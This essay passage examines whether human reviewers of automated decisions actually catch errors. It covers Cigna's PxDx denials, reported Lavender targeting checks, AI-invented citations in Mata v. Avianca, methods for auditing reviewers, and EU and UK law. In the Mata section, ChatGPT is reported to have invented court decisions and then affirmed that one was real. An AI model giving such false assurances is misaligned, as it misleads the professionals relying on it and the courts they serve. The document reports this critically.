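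### Cigna's bulk denials

In many American states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared the code for each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the codes didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor for refusal. Former employees said that the doctors signed refusals in batches without seeing patient records, and one said that 50 took about ten seconds. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

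The evidence consists of company documents and interviews with former staff, some of them anonymous. An internal spreadsheet listed how many PxDx cases each doctor had handled, including one who had handled 121,000 in two months.

Reviewing a claim in the usual way and refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014, it estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A proper review would probably have cost more than that, so it was the quick signature that made these refusals worthwhile.

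Cigna replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines, and sends the rest to medical directors for review. The company didn't say how long that review takes or whether the doctors open the file. The 94% counts claims the software approved, so it doesn't measure how carefully the doctors reviewed the other 6%.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could make the decision as long as a medical director "pushes the button". But the judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations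 were true, and no court has yet decided what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also found that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remain and the trial is set for November 2027.

Cigna (2025) denies in court that PxDx is an "algorithm". It is one in the ordinary sense, but it follows a fixed list and doesn't learn from data. Signing refusals in batches without opening the files would be just as much of a problem with AI. But someone can read a list of 50 procedures, find a bad rule and fix it for every patient. A language model has no such list and may pay one claim and refuse another that is nearly identical, so signing its refusals unread is even harder to defend.

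A similar lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that critics say UnitedHealth used to cut off care for older patients. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the suit has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information. The widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate comes from the share of appealed refusals that patients won. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients who were refused care appeal, and 9 of them win. That share is 90%, but the error rate for all 1,000 refusals could be anything from 0.9% to 99.9%, because nobody has checked the other 990.

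### Reported 20-second checks in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the target was male. They didn't have to examine why the system had chosen the person or look at the raw intelligence. One source called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp".

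These accounts come from unnamed intelligence sources, and the army denies them. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the army's statement that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". The army says its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify each target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that both accounts describe software that brings information together for targeting. They differ on how much checking follows. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* explains that outsiders can't fully settle this without access to the army's systems.

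According to sources cited by Ynet, an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's results and put its accuracy at 90% before the army approved its extensive use. If so, the army had some evidence of how reliable the system was. But about 100 of every 1,000 people it marked would be marked wrongly, and if nearly all of those were men, checking their sex would save almost none of them. Extra time would help only if officers used it to examine the intelligence. Informed delegation requires checks that match the harm an error could do, which in this case was killing the wrong person.

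### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Lawyers usually have time to check their citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, one lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting brief. It cited court decisions that didn't exist. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and got the reply that it was. Searching a legal database would have shown within minutes that the decisions didn't exist. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after the other side couldn't find them.

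The evidence here is much stronger than in the other two cases, because the invented citations are in the court record and the lawyers admitted what had happened. Under Rule 11 of the American federal court rules, anyone who signs a filing vouches that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it. This duty is the same whether a mistake came from a chatbot or a junior colleague.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It passed 1,000 entries in the first half of 2026. The number of sanctioned lawyers is smaller, because many entries involve people who represented themselves and courts didn't always impose a penalty. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the count can't show what share of them go unchecked. But some people still don't look up their citations, despite the fines and public embarrassment others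 have faced.

### Why an approval rate proves little

Cigna's doctors seem to have signed nearly every refusal that reached them. That alone doesn't show that they reviewed the cases poorly, because an excellent reviewer would also approve nearly everything from a very reliable system. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 30 are wrong, and four people review them.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Errors caught | Good outputs rejected |
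|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the 30 wrong outputs | 97% | 30 | 0 |
| Rejects 30 outputs at random | 97% | About 1 | About 29 |
| Rejects 100 outputs, including 25 wrong ones | 90% | 25 | 75 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A manager who saw only the approval rates couldn't tell the perfect reviewer from the one who rejects at random, and might conclude that the person who rejected 100 outputs was the most careful. Requiring reviewers to reject at least 3% of outputs wouldn't help, because they could meet the target without reading anything.

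### How to audit a reviewer

An organisation can directly measure how many errors a reviewer catches by planting some. It adds outputs it knows are wrong to the ordinary queue, counts how many the reviewer rejects, and withdraws the rest before they take effect. A precise estimate takes about 100 planted errors, but 20 are enough to identify a reviewer who isn't looking. Someone who rejects 3% of outputs at random would catch three or more of the 20 about one time in 50. A reviewer who normally catches 70% of errors would catch at least ten about 98% of the time.

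The planted errors need to resemble the AI's mistakes, since a reviewer who catches an absurd error may still miss a plausible one. Auditors must also count the good outputs a reviewer rejects, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Errors from ordinary work can serve the same purpose, but auditors can't rely on complaints to find them. People complain about errors that a reviewer approved, and hardly ever about ones the reviewer stopped. If a reviewer caught 29 of 30 errors, the complaints would therefore show one missed error and none caught. A better method is to have an expert look for errors in a random sample of cases, without seeing the reviewer's decisions, and then count how many of those errors the reviewer had rejected.

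Checking only the cases where the reviewer overruled the AI is less work, because there are so few of them, but it can't show how many errors the reviewer approved. A reviewer who rejected one obvious error and approved the other 999 outputs would pass such an audit even if 29 of those outputs were wrong. If the auditor also re-examined 100 of the approved outputs at random, there would be about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 29 errors. If the auditor found none, the error rate among approved outputs would probably be below 3%.

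Time records can prove that someone didn't review a case, but not that they did. If a skilled person needs at least a minute to open a file and read the relevant page, nobody can do it in 1.2 seconds. But a reviewer who takes five minutes may have spent four of them on the phone. Averages can also mislead, because someone who spends ten minutes on each of ten difficult cases and one second on each of 990 easy ones averages about seven seconds per case. That could be a sensible use of time if the easy cases really are easy, so auditors should look at how long each case took and what was at stake in it.

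### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to make effective human oversight possible. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

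Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones this to 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

These articles mainly concern what overseers are able to do, and neither sets a minimum share of errors they must catch. A company could provide a clear display, a training course and a reject button, and its reviewers might still miss most mistakes. Knowing about automation bias may not protect them much either, since even the trained doctors in Pakistan did worse when the AI's advice contained errors. The Act also excludes military systems like Lavender, and it probably wouldn't cover PxDx even in Europe, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only applies rules people wrote.

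Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not the processing involves AI. Exceptions include decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. A company can also avoid the restriction by having a person make the decision, which gives it a reason to appoint a nominal reviewer. In guidelines meant to prevent this, European data protection authorities say that a token gesture doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

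In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The case involved a lender that refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even when an employee of the lender makes the final decision.

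A high rate of agreement between staff decisions and a score doesn't prove that a lender draws strongly on the score, since staff might have made the same decisions without it. To measure its influence, the lender could withhold the score from staff for a random share of applications, as the court in Wisconsin did with its risk assessments.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The new rules let companies make more of these decisions, provided people can contest them and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information, such as health data.

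In 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions. In its earlier guidance on AI, it asks that reviewers take an active part, weigh the recommendation against other information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Cigna's doctors, as former employees describe them, would not meet that standard. A reviewer who reads each file for two minutes and agrees with the AI 99% of the time is harder to classify. A regulator would need to know whether that reviewer catches errors, and can't tell from the reading time or the agreement rate.

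### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that rules like these can do harm. Green examined 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, insist on human discretion or require meaningful human input. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to frontline staff.

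Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and produce evidence that people can oversee it as the agency proposes. The agency would then need democratic approval for its case.

The experiments with planted errors mostly support Green's claim about what people can do. In one exception, law students caught most of an AI's mistakes in debt cases, where they could compare its answers with quoted passages. It is harder to test whether oversight rules keep bad systems in use, because nobody knows whether an agency would have abandoned a system if it couldn't add a reviewer. Cigna is a suggestive example from the private sector, because the doctors' signatures let it argue that it had kept its promise that a medical director would decide. Green's remedy could also do harm where an algorithm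 makes fewer mistakes than an agency's staff, because people would suffer from the staff's extra mistakes until the algorithm was approved.

Other researchers have tried to specify when oversight works. The four conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* concern the individual overseer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add conditions for the organisation, such as enough time, clear responsibilities and deliberately assigned roles. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an approval step that does neither is not effective oversight.

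They also argue that reviewing outputs one at a time is often not enough. Other people should look for patterns across many outputs so that they can retrain or redesign the system, and compliance staff should enforce legal duties. Suppose that 20 of the 30 errors in every 1,000 outputs come from a single fault. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors will miss about six of those 20 in each 1,000 outputs, but someone who notices the pattern can fix the fault and prevent all 20.

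This partly answers Green, whose main target is reliance on individual reviewers. But Gaube and colleagues offer no evidence that organisations which follow their framework catch more errors. They also accept that people may sometimes be unable to oversee a system at all. In that case, an organisation has to decide whether the AI is safe enough to use without a reviewer, and stop using it if it isn't.

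### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its builders. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on their control panel had suggested that a stuck-open valve was closed.

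In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with less control also feel less responsible. They had 274 people watch ten videos of a delivery drone facing difficulties such as bad weather. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI had ruled out two, four or five of the actions as unsafe. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

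Participants whom the AI left with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, and felt they had understood and caused less of what happened. Their position was much like that of a reviewer who can only approve or reject an AI's decision. Participants with two actions felt about as responsible as those with all six, but chose no more accurately. Accuracy improved only when the AI left a single action, which was the right one in every video before the last.

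A company might therefore be able to make reviewers feel responsible by giving them a second button, without improving their decisions. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such "pseudo-choices". However, the study was a simulation with no real consequences, and the participants weren't trained overseers. It also measured how responsible people felt, not how much blame they deserved.

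Elish's argument doesn't excuse every reviewer. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had the time, knowledge and authority to check their citations, so it was fair to fine them. When another reviewer misses most of the errors planted in a test, an organisation can find out who is at fault by giving a skilled colleague the same information and time per case. If the colleague also misses most of the errors, the fault lies with whoever designed the review, but if the colleague catches most of them, the reviewer bears more of the blame.
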